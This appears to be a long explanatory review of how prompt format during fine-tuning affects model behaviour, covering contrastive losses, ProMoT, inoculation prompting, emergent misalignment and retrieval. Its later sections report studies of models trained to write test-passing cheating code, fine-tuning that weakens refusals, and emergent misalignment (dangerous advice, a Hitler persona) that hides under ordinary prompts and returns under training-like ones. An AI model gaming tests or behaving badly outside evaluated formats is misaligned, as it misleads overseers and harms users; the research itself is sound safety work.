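ℓ = −log [ exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(s(h, hⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here h is the model's internal vector at the last token of a training example, which consists of an instruction, a question and an answer. The vector h⁺ comes from the same question and answer with a reworded instruction. Each hⱼ⁻ comes from the same instruction with a different question and answer. The function s is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The constant τ, set to 0.05, magnifies small differences in similarity.

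If h has a similarity of 0.9 with the reworded example and 0.8 with a single contrasting example, the loss is about 0.13. If both similarities are 0.9, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by moving reworded versions of an example together and moving examples with different answers apart.

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on 52,000 examples with one paraphrased instruction each. They tested it on ten language-understanding datasets with PromptBench, a benchmark that alters instructions with typing errors, replacement words, random strings and paraphrases. They report an average gain of 2.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, but the averages in their results table imply 2.9.

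The gain was largest for replacement words, at 4.4 points, and smallest for paraphrases, at 1.5, even though paraphrasing was the only variation used in training. Accuracy on unaltered instructions rose by 1.9 points, so part of the average gain reflects better performance on the tasks themselves. The loss separates examples with different answers, which could directly help a model classify them. Among tasks, the gains were largest for judging grammar (6.3 points) and recognising paraphrases (5.4 points).

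Yan and colleagues chose tasks that were all in the training data so that unfamiliar content wouldn't affect the comparison. Their test therefore can't show whether CoIN helps with new content.

### Keeping the format out of the model's weights

Fine-tuning a model on one task can lead it to answer other tasks in the same form. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, call this format specialization. They fine-tuned mT5, a pretrained multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, a task in which the answer is "True" if one sentence follows from another and "False" if it doesn't. After 300 fine-tuning updates, the model answered "True" or "False" to 90% of general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, even though each came with one demonstration. After 500 updates, it gave one of those two answers to over 99% of requests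 for a German translation.

Wang and colleagues use "format" more broadly than in "prompt format", to include the language, length and style of answers. To find out when the model learns these features, they shuffled the RTE labels. The answers were still "True" or "False", but they no longer depended on the sentences, so a model could learn only the form of an answer from them. They then compared the gradients (the directions in which training would change the weights) on the shuffled and original data. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was almost 1 at the start of fine-tuning and about 0.2 after 400 updates. This suggests that the model first learned which words to answer with, and only later when each was correct.

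Their method, ProMoT, tries to store the early learning outside the model:

1. **Train a soft prompt** on the task without changing the model. It is too small to learn the whole task well, but it can learn the form of the answers.
2. **Train the model** with the finished soft prompt in front of every input. The soft prompt already supplies the format, so the weights have less need to learn it.
3. **Remove the soft prompt** for other tasks, and keep it for tasks in the trained format.

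The table shows results on tasks not used for fine-tuning, with four demonstrations in each prompt. Each task has its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row. CB is another test of whether one statement follows from another, and XSum tests summarization of news articles.

| Test task | Pretrained mT5 | RTE, standard | RTE, ProMoT | English–French, standard | English–French, ProMoT |
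|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 51.8 | 82.1 | 67.9 | 32.1 | 57.1 |
| TriviaQA | 19.0 | 0.1 | 18.7 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| English–German translation | 8.8 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 15.6 |
| XSum | 2.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

After standard fine-tuning on RTE, the model kept its ability only on tasks with similar answers. With ProMoT, it kept almost all of its performance on TriviaQA, and training on English–French translation improved its translation into German. On the trained tasks, ProMoT scored 92.8% on RTE, compared with 92.1% for standard fine-tuning, and lost half a point on French translation.

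Training on French translation with ProMoT still lowered scores on TriviaQA and XSum. Standard fine-tuning on RTE was better than ProMoT for CB, where the specialized answers were useful. The improvement on XSum after RTE is smaller than it looks, because the pretrained model scored 6.4 when given one demonstration instead of four.

The order of the stages matters. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together on RTE, TriviaQA accuracy with one demonstration was 0.75%, compared with 17.6% for ProMoT. But ProMoT starts from a pretrained model and usually fine-tunes it on a single task, so these results are weak evidence about a chat assistant trained on thousands of kinds of instruction.

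### How the methods compare under the same conditions

Each of these papers used its own models and tests, but in *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on the same 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using eight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They varied the layout as Sclar and colleagues did and measured the spread across ten formats. The baseline was the original model with two demonstrations in the prompt.

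The main training method was LoRA fine-tuning on examples in varied formats. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. It raised accuracy considerably, but significantly reduced the spread in accuracy across formats for only one of the eight models and increased it for another. Adding a loss that penalises inconsistent answers, similar to the one Sun and colleagues used, gave even less favourable results.

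The most effective method, batch calibration, involved no training. It estimates how strongly a prompt format favours each answer option by averaging the model's probabilities over a batch of questions, then corrects the scores for that bias. If a colon makes option B more probable on every question, for example, the correction offsets the increase. Batch calibration significantly reduced the spread for six of the eight models and raised average accuracy for all of them.

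But it requires a fixed set of answer options and works best when each is correct about equally often. When 90% of the questions in each task had the same correct answer, its average rank among the five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2. If most of the coffee company's customers do need a technician, the correction could wrongly reduce the number of "Yes" answers.

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested LoRA on new content by training on an outside dataset. Accuracy on the 52 tasks fell below that of the original model given two demonstrations. New combinations of familiar separators, spacing and numbering made little difference, but LoRA had provided little robustness to begin with.

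The comparison was between LoRA with varied formats and an untrained model with demonstrations, not LoRA with one format, so it doesn't show that varying the training formats is useless. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) make the missing comparison in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They trained four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, using either one template per dataset or all the available templates, and tested them on 11 datasets from unseen tasks.

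Varied templates helped the two small models most. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the reference. Training on varied templates, with a single template in each batch (the examples behind one weight update), raised the average score with each dataset's worst template from 0.21 to 0.36 for Llama3.2-1B and from 0.31 to 0.45 for Qwen3-0.6B. Training on one template for five times as long didn't match these scores. These gains agree with the finding that varied prompts helped models follow renamed Sokoban commands. But for Llama3.1-8B, several ways of training on varied templates lowered the worst score.

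Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested CoIN and PPCL, a method that penalises a model for giving different output probabilities for equivalent prompts. On most models, neither outperformed the best method that trained on varied templates without an added loss. CoIN had the highest average word overlap on Qwen3-8B, and PPCL had the best accuracy on Llama3.1-8B. With every method, performance still differed by 40–57% between the best and worst templates.

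Their measurements suggest why the added losses help so little. CoIN strongly separated the internal representations of different examples when the prompt came with its answer, but hardly separated them at the end of the prompt, before the answer. This may be because CoIN's loss uses vectors taken after the answer, and the reworded example has the same answer as the original while the contrasting examples have different ones. A model can therefore reduce the loss by representing the answer, without learning that two instructions mean the same thing.

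On the training tasks, PPCL made the two Llama models' output probabilities more consistent across templates than any other method did. It lost this advantage on the new tasks, where its probabilities for Llama3.2-1B were the least consistent among the methods that used several templates.

These results come from small models and mostly short answers, and Sadrieh and Štefánik didn't tune CoIN's settings for their models. Scoring by word overlap can also penalise a correct answer that is worded differently, the problem Hua and colleagues identified. However, a second measure based on the probabilities of the answer options gave mostly similar results.

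### Choosing the wording of the training prompt

The wording of training prompts can affect a model's performance on tasks other than the one being trained. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Training Prompt Matters*) fine-tuned models on one task and then on a second, using 21 equivalent prompts for the second task. The choice of prompt barely affected performance on the second task, but it strongly affected how well the models retained the first task and how well they performed on a third that they had not been trained on.

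In one run with Llama-2-7b-chat, the second task was to summarise Amazon reviews. Compared with the original prompt, one paraphrase lowered performance on the first and third tasks by 65% and 55%, while another raised it by 91% and 52%. These are relative changes, which can be large when the original score is low. Prompts that reduced forgetting also tended to improve performance on new tasks.

The best predictor of these effects was the model's loss on the second task before training on it. This finding led to SAPO, a method for choosing training prompts. A language model writes about 20 paraphrases of the training prompt, and the developer measures the loss for each on a sample of the data and trains with the one that has the lowest loss. Shi and colleagues, who developed SAPO, suggest that a low-loss prompt makes better use of what the model can already do, so training interferes less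 with other tasks. In support of this, gradients for the current task were more closely aligned with those for other tasks when the prompt's loss was lower.

Shi and colleagues combined SAPO with several existing training methods, using four models and four sequences of tasks. To measure performance on new content, they averaged the change in performance on later tasks in a sequence before the model trained on them. SAPO improved this measure in 44 of 48 comparisons, with an average gain of 1.3 points across all 48. Choosing the paraphrase with the highest loss instead usually made results worse, which suggests that the gain depends on how the paraphrase is selected and doesn't come merely from replacing a poor original prompt.

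SAPO doesn't address format mismatch directly, because the researchers tested each trained task only with the prompt they had used to train it. A coffee company could use SAPO to choose a web-form layout that does less damage to its assistant's other abilities, but would still need to test how the assistant handles chat messages.

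## Training with one prompt and deploying with another on purpose

Varied templates and consistency losses aim to make a model behave the same way under every format, but sometimes a developer wants behaviour to depend on the prompt. Training on a constant prompt can tie a behaviour to that prompt, so deploying with a different one may avoid an unwanted side effect of training. ProMoT does this with a soft prompt that developers can remove after training.

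Suppose the coffee company's old replies are accurate, but nearly all of them end by recommending an extended warranty. The company wants an assistant that answers questions about its machines accurately without recommending the warranty. Rewriting thousands of replies would be expensive, so the company instead changes the training prompts and uses different ones with customers. This works only if the model's knowledge of the machines carries over to the prompts used with customers and the warranty recommendation doesn't.

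### Leaving the safety prompt out of training

Before releasing a chat model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests, but further fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the data is harmless. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that how much the refusals weaken depends on the prompt. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, and also fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on medical consultations (ChatDoctor) and general instructions (OpenOrca).

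Some prompts were plain, and others included a safety prompt, a paragraph that tells the model to be helpful, honest and safe. To measure safety, Lyu and colleagues sent each model 400 direct requests for harmful help and counted the responses that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for harmfulness. The table gives percentages. Accuracy is on GSM8K for the models trained on it, and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, for the model trained on OpenOrca.

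| Training prompt | Prompt in use | Llama, GSM8K: accuracy | Harmful | GPT-3.5, GSM8K: accuracy | Harmful | Llama, OpenOrca: accuracy | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 20.3 | 2.8 | 71.1 | 27.3 | 56.6 | 2.8 |
| No fine-tuning | Safety | 6.5 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 0.8 | 34.6 | 0.8 |
| Plain | Plain | 33.4 | 11.0 | 72.7 | 22.8 | 65.7 | 36.3 |
| Safety | Safety | 33.5 | 18.1 | 73.1 | 27.0 | 53.0 | 21.5 |
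| Safety | Plain | 31.6 | 6.8 | 71.0 | 36.3 | 58.4 | 18.5 |
| Plain | Safety | 30.0 | 1.1 | 72.4 | 4.5 | 66.0 | 2.5 |

The last row shows the method Lyu and colleagues recommend, "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", which leaves the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adds it in use. When tested with the safety prompt, the Llama model fine-tuned on GSM8K with that prompt gave harmful answers to 18.1% of the requests, compared with 1.1% for the model fine-tuned without it. Both models received the same prompt in the test, so the difference comes from training. The method lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 3.5 points.

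A mismatch between training and use doesn't protect a model by itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers most often (36.3%) when it was fine-tuned with the safety prompt and then used with plain prompts. The pattern may arise because fine-tuning on mathematics with the safety prompt repeatedly pairs that prompt with ordinary, compliant answers, which weakens its association with refusals. Lyu and colleagues say their understanding of the method "remains quite limited".

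The benefit also depends on how much damage there is to prevent. Training on ChatDoctor barely weakened Llama's refusals. When the safety prompt was present in both training and deployment, 3.8% of the model's answers were harmful, compared with 1.5% under the recommended method. The OpenOrca figures come from a single training run.

Another way to preserve refusals is to add examples of them to the training data. When Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 harmful requests paired with safe responses, harmful answers to direct requests became rare under every combination of prompts. They then wrote 100 requests that start like a GSM8K problem and end by asking for something harmful. The model gave harmful answers to 12% of these when the safety prompt was used in both training and deployment, and to 4% when it was used only in deployment. The test is small, and all 100 requests have the same harmful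 aim, but it suggests that changing the prompt between training and deployment can help with requests that the added examples don't resemble.

### Asking for the unwanted trait in training

Lyu and colleagues used harmless training data, but sometimes the data shows a bad trait, like the sales pitch in the coffee company's replies. Inoculation prompting keeps those responses but adds an instruction to each training prompt asking for the trait, then drops the instruction in deployment. The coffee company would add "End by recommending the extended warranty" to its training prompts and leave it out when customers write in. Two groups developed the method independently and published it under the same main title.

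*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to show it everywhere. The SFT loss gives a rough idea of why. Suppose the first word of the pitch has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The loss on that word, −log p, is about 4.6 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. The gradient with respect to the model's raw score for the word is p − 1, which is −0.99 without the instruction and −0.10 with it. So at the start of training, the push towards the pitch is about a tenth as strong with the instruction.

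Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems, with half of the answers in Spanish and half in French. On general chat prompts, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples only. When tested without that instruction, the new model reliably answered in French. When they instead put the corresponding French instruction before the French examples only, the model answered in Spanish.

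In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on code that cheats. They trained Qwen2-7B, a pretrained model, on programming solutions that pass the test shown in the prompt but don't solve the problem in general. The inoculation instructions asked for such solutions. Although every training example cheated, the model wrote more correct solutions than before this training with two of the four instructions. Improving on the original model is easier than it sounds, because a pretrained model can learn code syntax and how to follow a request even from solutions that cheat.

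All four instructions also worked better than an adapted version of Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, in which Wichers and colleagues put a request for good behaviour in the user's message at test time. Lyu and colleagues designed the original method to preserve existing refusals during training on harmless data, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. It suggests that a safety instruction at test time is a weak remedy when the training responses demonstrate the problem.

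### Whether the instruction prevents learning or confines it

A simpler explanation for these results is that the model may learn the trait fully but connect it to the training prompt, so the trait disappears when the prompt is removed. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) calls this conditionalization and finds that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt in training can stop learned traits from appearing when that prompt is absent.

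The Spanish and French experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Every Spanish example had a system prompt and no French example did, so a model that merely associated "no system prompt" with French would pass the test. In a more informative experiment by Tan and colleagues, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, and every prompt included an instruction to speak Spanish. If the model had tied everything it learned to that instruction, both traits should have disappeared in the test. Instead, it answered in English and still often used capitals.

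But the model used capitals less than it would have without the instruction, and Tan and colleagues couldn't say why. Conditionalization would explain this, since Riché and Warncke report that inoculation can suppress traits the developer wants to keep. They found that rephrasing the inoculation prompt across training examples reduces the problem, much as varied commands did in Sokoban.

Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", worked much worse than a request for cheating code. Tan and colleagues similarly found that a sentence closely resembling an effective instruction, but not mentioning the unwanted behaviour, had no protective effect. The meaning of the instruction therefore matters. Conditionalization alone doesn't explain this, since any difference between training and use would then be enough.

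The evidence for Tan and colleagues' mechanism is also incomplete. In four comparisons, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait before training and how well it suppressed the trait after training. But none of their instructions made the original Qwen2-7B cheat, and several still worked on that model. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted trait in its set-ups. An instruction might raise a trait's probability too little to show up in sampled answers, so these cases don't refute the mechanism, but they make it harder to choose a good instruction in advance.

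### What inoculation costs

The developer has to know what the unwanted trait is before training. The coffee company can inoculate against a sales pitch it has noticed, but not against a habit in the old replies that nobody has spotted.

Small changes in wording can also weaken an inoculation prompt. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on examples in which users propose correct solutions to math problems and receive praise. This training can teach the model to agree with wrong solutions too. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked as an inoculation prompt, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective.

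In two of the six models tested, inoculation made the model more likely to show the unwanted behaviour when a prompt asked for it. Preliminary experiments suggest that inoculation protects less well with longer training. When the training data didn't contain the unwanted trait, inoculation didn't significantly reduce performance on the trained tasks, but it did reduce one model's ability to follow explicit instructions.

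### Emergent misalignment and the format of the prompt

The same question about prompts matters more for emergent misalignment than for an occasional warranty pitch, which a company can tolerate. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first described this in 2025, in models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user. In ordinary conversation, those models also gave dangerous advice and praised extremists.

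The effect depended on prompt format from the start. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4o's share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks it had trained on, even though the questions still had nothing to do with insecure code.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing the format of training prompts, but not their content, could also greatly affect how much misalignment resulted. The prompts were rewritten as requests for advice, general chat or coding tasks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examined how misalignment is removed. A few well-behaved examples at first seemed to erase it almost immediately, but much of that effect came from a difference in response length. When lengths were similar, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

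### Traits that return under familiar prompts

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. They asked each model the same general questions in an ordinary prompt and in one that resembled the training data, for instance by asking for a code-like layout. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training | Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt resembling training |
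|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.4 |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0 | 7.1 |

Mixing helpful chats into the training data made the models look safe under ordinary prompts but left 22.3% misalignment under the code-like prompt. Training on helpful chats afterwards left only 0.4%. Dubiński and colleagues are right that both remedies leave some misalignment, but the second leaves far less. Asking for insecure code for teaching purposes resembles inoculation, because the request gives a harmless reason for the response. GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment after training on such requests, even when tested with a similar prompt.

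A subject familiar from training can have the same effect as a familiar layout. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to three general questions. When they reworded the questions to mention fishing, seafood or the maritime industry, 1.4% to 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A test that varied only the layout would have missed this.

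Inoculation prompting had similar gaps. One dataset trains a model to adopt Hitler's persona using innocuous biographical answers in a distinctive layout. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave Hitler as its name in 31% of answers to prompts with that layout. With inoculation, seven of ten models gave that name in at most 1% of answers. But when Dubiński and colleagues restored the inoculation prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%.

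Some instructions that only resembled the inoculation prompt also brought the persona back, including one with the opposite meaning. Results varied widely between training runs, from 0% to 90% for one such instruction. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the wording was very similar. If the coffee company's assistant behaved like the more affected models, adding "Never recommend the extended warranty" to its prompt could bring the sales pitch back.

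Two other papers partly support this account. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to an earlier stage of training, and every cue it tested that resembled the later fine-tuning prompt raised misalignment. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that restore a suppressed behaviour most strongly are closer to the inoculation context in the model's internal representations. Such closeness was associated with better accuracy in Sun and colleagues' tests, but here it is harmful because it brings back the behaviour the developer wanted to remove.

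The effect isn't universal. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of the inoculation experiments on Qwen3-32B, using a dataset of deliberately wrong trivia answers. Only 3 of 721 answers were misaligned under harmless prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, in line with the low rate Dubiński and colleagues had found for that model and dataset.

### Inoculation in a laboratory's own training

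Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. The models in that study had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The study tested them without the inoculation prompt, so the reduction doesn't show how they behave when a similar prompt appears in deployment.

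Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons why the method might work better in reinforcement learning than in their own experiments. One is that the model then trains on responses it produced itself under the inoculation prompt. They approximated this with supervised fine-tuning on the trivia dataset. With the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave 11.6% misaligned answers after training on its own responses and 21.6% after training on another model's. The version trained on its own responses gave no misaligned answers under a harmless variant of the prompt or one with the opposite meaning. The benefit varied by model. Under a longer inoculation prompt, it was substantial for DeepSeek-V3.1 but absent for Qwen3-32B.

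The Claude models also reasoned before answering, and Dubiński and colleagues argue that such reasoning can supply a harmless explanation for the bad behaviour. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on responses with reasoning lowered misalignment under the restored prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same responses with the reasoning removed lowered it to 6.3%, so about four fifths of the improvement occurred without any reasoning in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the empty reasoning tags left in those responses may have had some effect.

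Developers can also train directly against the return of the trait. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) starts with an inoculated model and collects its answers without the inoculation prompt. It then restores the prompt and trains the model to give the same answers. Gautam and Shah (2026), in *sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, a post on the same project, report that this reduces misalignment with little downside. However, developers can't list every prompt that might act like the inoculation prompt, so the training may not cover them all.

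### What a clean test result covers

Inoculation and Pure Tuning, Safe Testing work because a model can behave differently under two prompts. For the same reason, good behaviour under one prompt is weak evidence about behaviour under another. If r(f) is the rate of bad answers under format f, and π(f) is the share of prompts in use that have that format, the overall rate is

r = Σ_f π(f) r(f)

Suppose 1% of prompts have a code-like layout, 22% of the answers to those prompts are misaligned, and no other answers are. The overall rate of misaligned answers is then 0.22%. A test with 800 prompts drawn at random from actual use would include about eight with that layout, and it would have a 17% chance of finding no misaligned answers. If all 800 prompts had the code-like layout, the same model would give about 176 misaligned answers.

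A tester who knows the training data can include its layouts, subjects and instructions in the test, but someone who buys access to a finished model usually can't. This can matter outside small experiments. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent.

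How much the gap matters also depends on who controls the part of the prompt that changes. Lyu and colleagues assume that the company running the model adds the safety prompt to every message and users can't remove it, so the company mainly needs to know how the model behaves with that prompt. But the company can't control the layout or subject of users' messages, which might contain a piece of code or a question about fishing. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone who runs the model can leave out the safety prompt or use the training prompt instead.

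## What retrieved documents fix and what they change

Changing a prompt can bring out what a model has already learned, but it can't tell the coffee company's assistant how to replace the belt on a vacuum cleaner that was absent from its training data. Retrieval can supply those instructions if the company's software finds the right page of the manual and pastes it into the prompt. But the assistant's training prompts never included such a block of text, so fixing the content mismatch can create a format mismatch.

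### From a customer's message to an answer

Suppose a customer types "it's stopped sucking, help" into the chat window. The software then works through five steps:

1. **Query:** It turns the message into a search query, perhaps adding the product name from the customer's account.
2. **Search:** It compares the query with every chunk in the store. A chunk is a short stretch of a document, such as one section of a manual.
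3. **Selection:** It keeps the chunks with the highest scores, up to a fixed number or length.
4. **Insertion:** It places those chunks in the prompt, usually before the question and under a label.
5. **Answer:** The model writes a reply based on the longer prompt.

One common way to score chunks, BM25, counts shared words. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, used it to search engineering handbooks:

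score(Q, D) = Σₜ IDF(t) · (k₁ + 1) f(t, D) / (f(t, D) + K(D))

The sum runs over the words t in the query Q, and f(t, D) is the number of times t occurs in chunk D. IDF(t) is larger for words that occur in fewer chunks, K(D) grows with the length of D, and k₁ is a constant. With the settings in that study, a word that occurs ten times in a chunk of average length counts about 2.2 times as much as a word that occurs once.

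The other common method uses an embedding model to convert the query and each chunk into vectors, then ranks the chunks by how similar their vectors are to the query's.

A customer's wording can therefore affect the result before the language model receives anything. BM25 does not match "sucking" to a manual page on "loss of suction". An embedding model may detect that the two are related, but the customer's message is still a short, vague query.

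The selection step determines whether the missing facts reach the model, and the insertion step changes the prompt's format. None of the five steps rewrites the chat message as a web form, so its wording remains just as unfamiliar to the model after retrieval.

Retrieval can also help when the right answer has changed since training, as with the company's warranty period. The software can paste the new policy into the prompt, although a model that has memorised the old period might still output the old one.

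### Adding retrieval to the four cells

We can add a second column to the invented accuracy figures for the coffee company, showing accuracy when the prompt includes a page from the right manual.

| Accuracy, % (invented) | Without manual page | With manual page |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee machines, web form | 90 | 84 |
| Vacuum cleaners, web form | 60 | 76 |
| Coffee machines, chat message | 70 | 65 |
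| Vacuum cleaners, chat message | 30 | 45 |

The model has already learned most of what the coffee-machine manuals contain, so the drop from 90 to 84 is a rough estimate of how much the unfamiliar block lowers performance. If the block also lowers performance by 6 points on web forms about vacuum cleaners, the facts in the manual raise it by 22 points there, and the company sees a net gain of 16.

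The score on chat messages about vacuum cleaners rises from 30 to 45, which is still 31 points below the score on web forms with the same page. To close that gap, the company would have to rewrite the messages or train the model on chat messages.

The estimate of 6 points assumes that the block does equal harm on both subjects, which may be wrong. A better test trains two copies of the model, one with manual pages in its prompts and one without, then gives both the same pages in use. If the copy trained with pages does better, that training probably helped, although the test should also compare the copies without any pages.

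### Training with a "Background:" field

*RA-DIT* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model. Its method has one part for the language model and one for the retriever, the component that searches the store.

The language model was trained on three copies of most examples, each with a different retrieved chunk. Each copy began with "Background:" and the chunk, followed by the original instruction. The loss was the usual SFT loss, with the chunk as part of the prompt. The reference answer stayed the same even if the chunk was irrelevant, so training also rewarded the model for answering from memory when the chunk didn't help.

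At inference, the system retrieves ten chunks but puts each one in its own prompt. It then averages the model's answer probabilities across these prompts, giving more weight to chunks that the retriever scored higher. Each prompt therefore has the same one-chunk layout as in training, however many chunks contribute to the answer.

To train the retriever, Lin, Chen and colleagues measured the probability that the language model assigned to the correct answer when given each chunk. They then adjusted the retriever to give higher scores to the chunks that raised this probability.

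The table gives average scores on six tasks not used in training, all with the original retriever. "Ordinary tuning" used the same datasets without retrieved chunks.

| Retrieved chunks | Demonstrations | No tuning | Ordinary tuning | Tuning with chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.6 | 24.9 | 29.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 47.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 44.3 | 47.8 | 51.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 56.6 | 55.6 | 55.8 |

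Adding ten retrieved chunks raised the ordinarily tuned model's score by 22.9 points, from 24.9 to 47.8. Tuning with chunks added another 3.2 points. The model therefore got most of the benefit of retrieval without training on retrieved chunks, although ordinary tuning included some reading-comprehension and summarization tasks that come with a text.

It's also unclear whether the 3.2 points come from learning to use the "Background:" field. The model tuned with chunks was 4.1 points ahead even when neither model received chunks, so the tuning may have improved its answers in some more general way.

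With five demonstrations in the prompt, the untuned model did best. Each demonstration had its own chunk, so the model already had examples of how chunks, questions and answers relate.

The paper's headline figures compare the complete method with an untuned model that also uses retrieval. The text reports an average gain of 8.9 points on four tasks without demonstrations, but the scores in the paper's results table imply a gain of 4.0.

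### The harm from irrelevant passages

A search can return a page that has nothing to do with the question. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, measured how much harm this does and whether training prevents it. They fine-tuned the pretrained model Llama-2-13B on about 1,000 single-step questions or about 400 to 500 multi-step ones.

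One version of the model trained without passages, and another trained with the top search result for each question. In the "mixed" version, each passage was equally likely to be the top result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question.

Natural Questions contains ordinary search questions, and 2WikiMQA contains questions that require facts from several articles. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require reasoning steps the question doesn't state, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift a rhinoceros. Each benchmark has its own measure, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

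| Passages in training | Passage in use | Natural Questions | 2WikiMQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34.1 | 42.2 | 69.8 |
| None | Top result | 42.8 | 64.6 | 67.1 |
| Top result | Top result | 46.3 | 66.7 | 69.0 |
| Mixed | Top result | 45.7 | 66.9 | 70.1 |
| None | Random | 31.1 | 40.4 | 66.6 |
| Top result | Random | 31.4 | 37.5 | 66.9 |
| Mixed | Random | 33.8 | 41.6 | 69.9 |

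For the model trained without passages, the effect of the top search result depended heavily on the task. It raised scores by 22.4 points on 2WikiMQA and 8.7 on Natural Questions, but lowered them by 2.7 on StrategyQA. The further gain from mixed training varied much less, from 2.3 to 3.0 points across the three tasks.

Random passages lowered the scores of the model trained without passages by a similar amount, between 1.8 and 3.2 points. Because these passages contain almost no useful facts, the drop is close to the effect of the block itself, although a random passage can also suggest a wrong answer. Mixed training removed nearly all of the drop. The invented coffee-company figures follow the same pattern, with the unfamiliar block offsetting part of the gain from the content.

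Training only with good passages did little to protect the model against irrelevant ones. On 2WikiMQA, the model that had always trained with the top result scored 37.5 with random passages, lower than the model that had never trained with passages. The passage in its training data was usually worth using, so it saw few examples where ignoring the passage was better.

The same problem appeared when Yoran and colleagues used demonstrations instead of fine-tuning. Accuracy on Natural Questions was 29.6% without retrieval. Adding a random passage to the test question lowered it to 28.2% if the demonstrations had no passages, and to 17.2% if each demonstration came with its top search result. Even when the test question came with its own top result, demonstrations without passages scored more than 2 points higher on average across five benchmarks. Including passages in both the demonstrations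 and the test question was therefore worse than including one only in the test question, probably because demonstrations with passages encouraged the model to rely on whatever the passage contained.

Some of the errors came from copying. In a sample of Natural Questions cases where the model was right without retrieval and wrong with a low-ranked passage, the wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time. With random passages, the figure was 37%, so irrelevant text can cause errors even when the model doesn't copy from it.

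A filter can prevent much of the harm from irrelevant passages without further training. Yoran and colleagues used a small model to check whether the retrieved passage supported the answer. If it didn't, they used the answer the language model gave without retrieval. The filter kept scores with random passages close to those without retrieval, but it also rejected many useful passages. On 2WikiMQA, it reduced the score with the top-ranked passage from 56.0 to 39.9.

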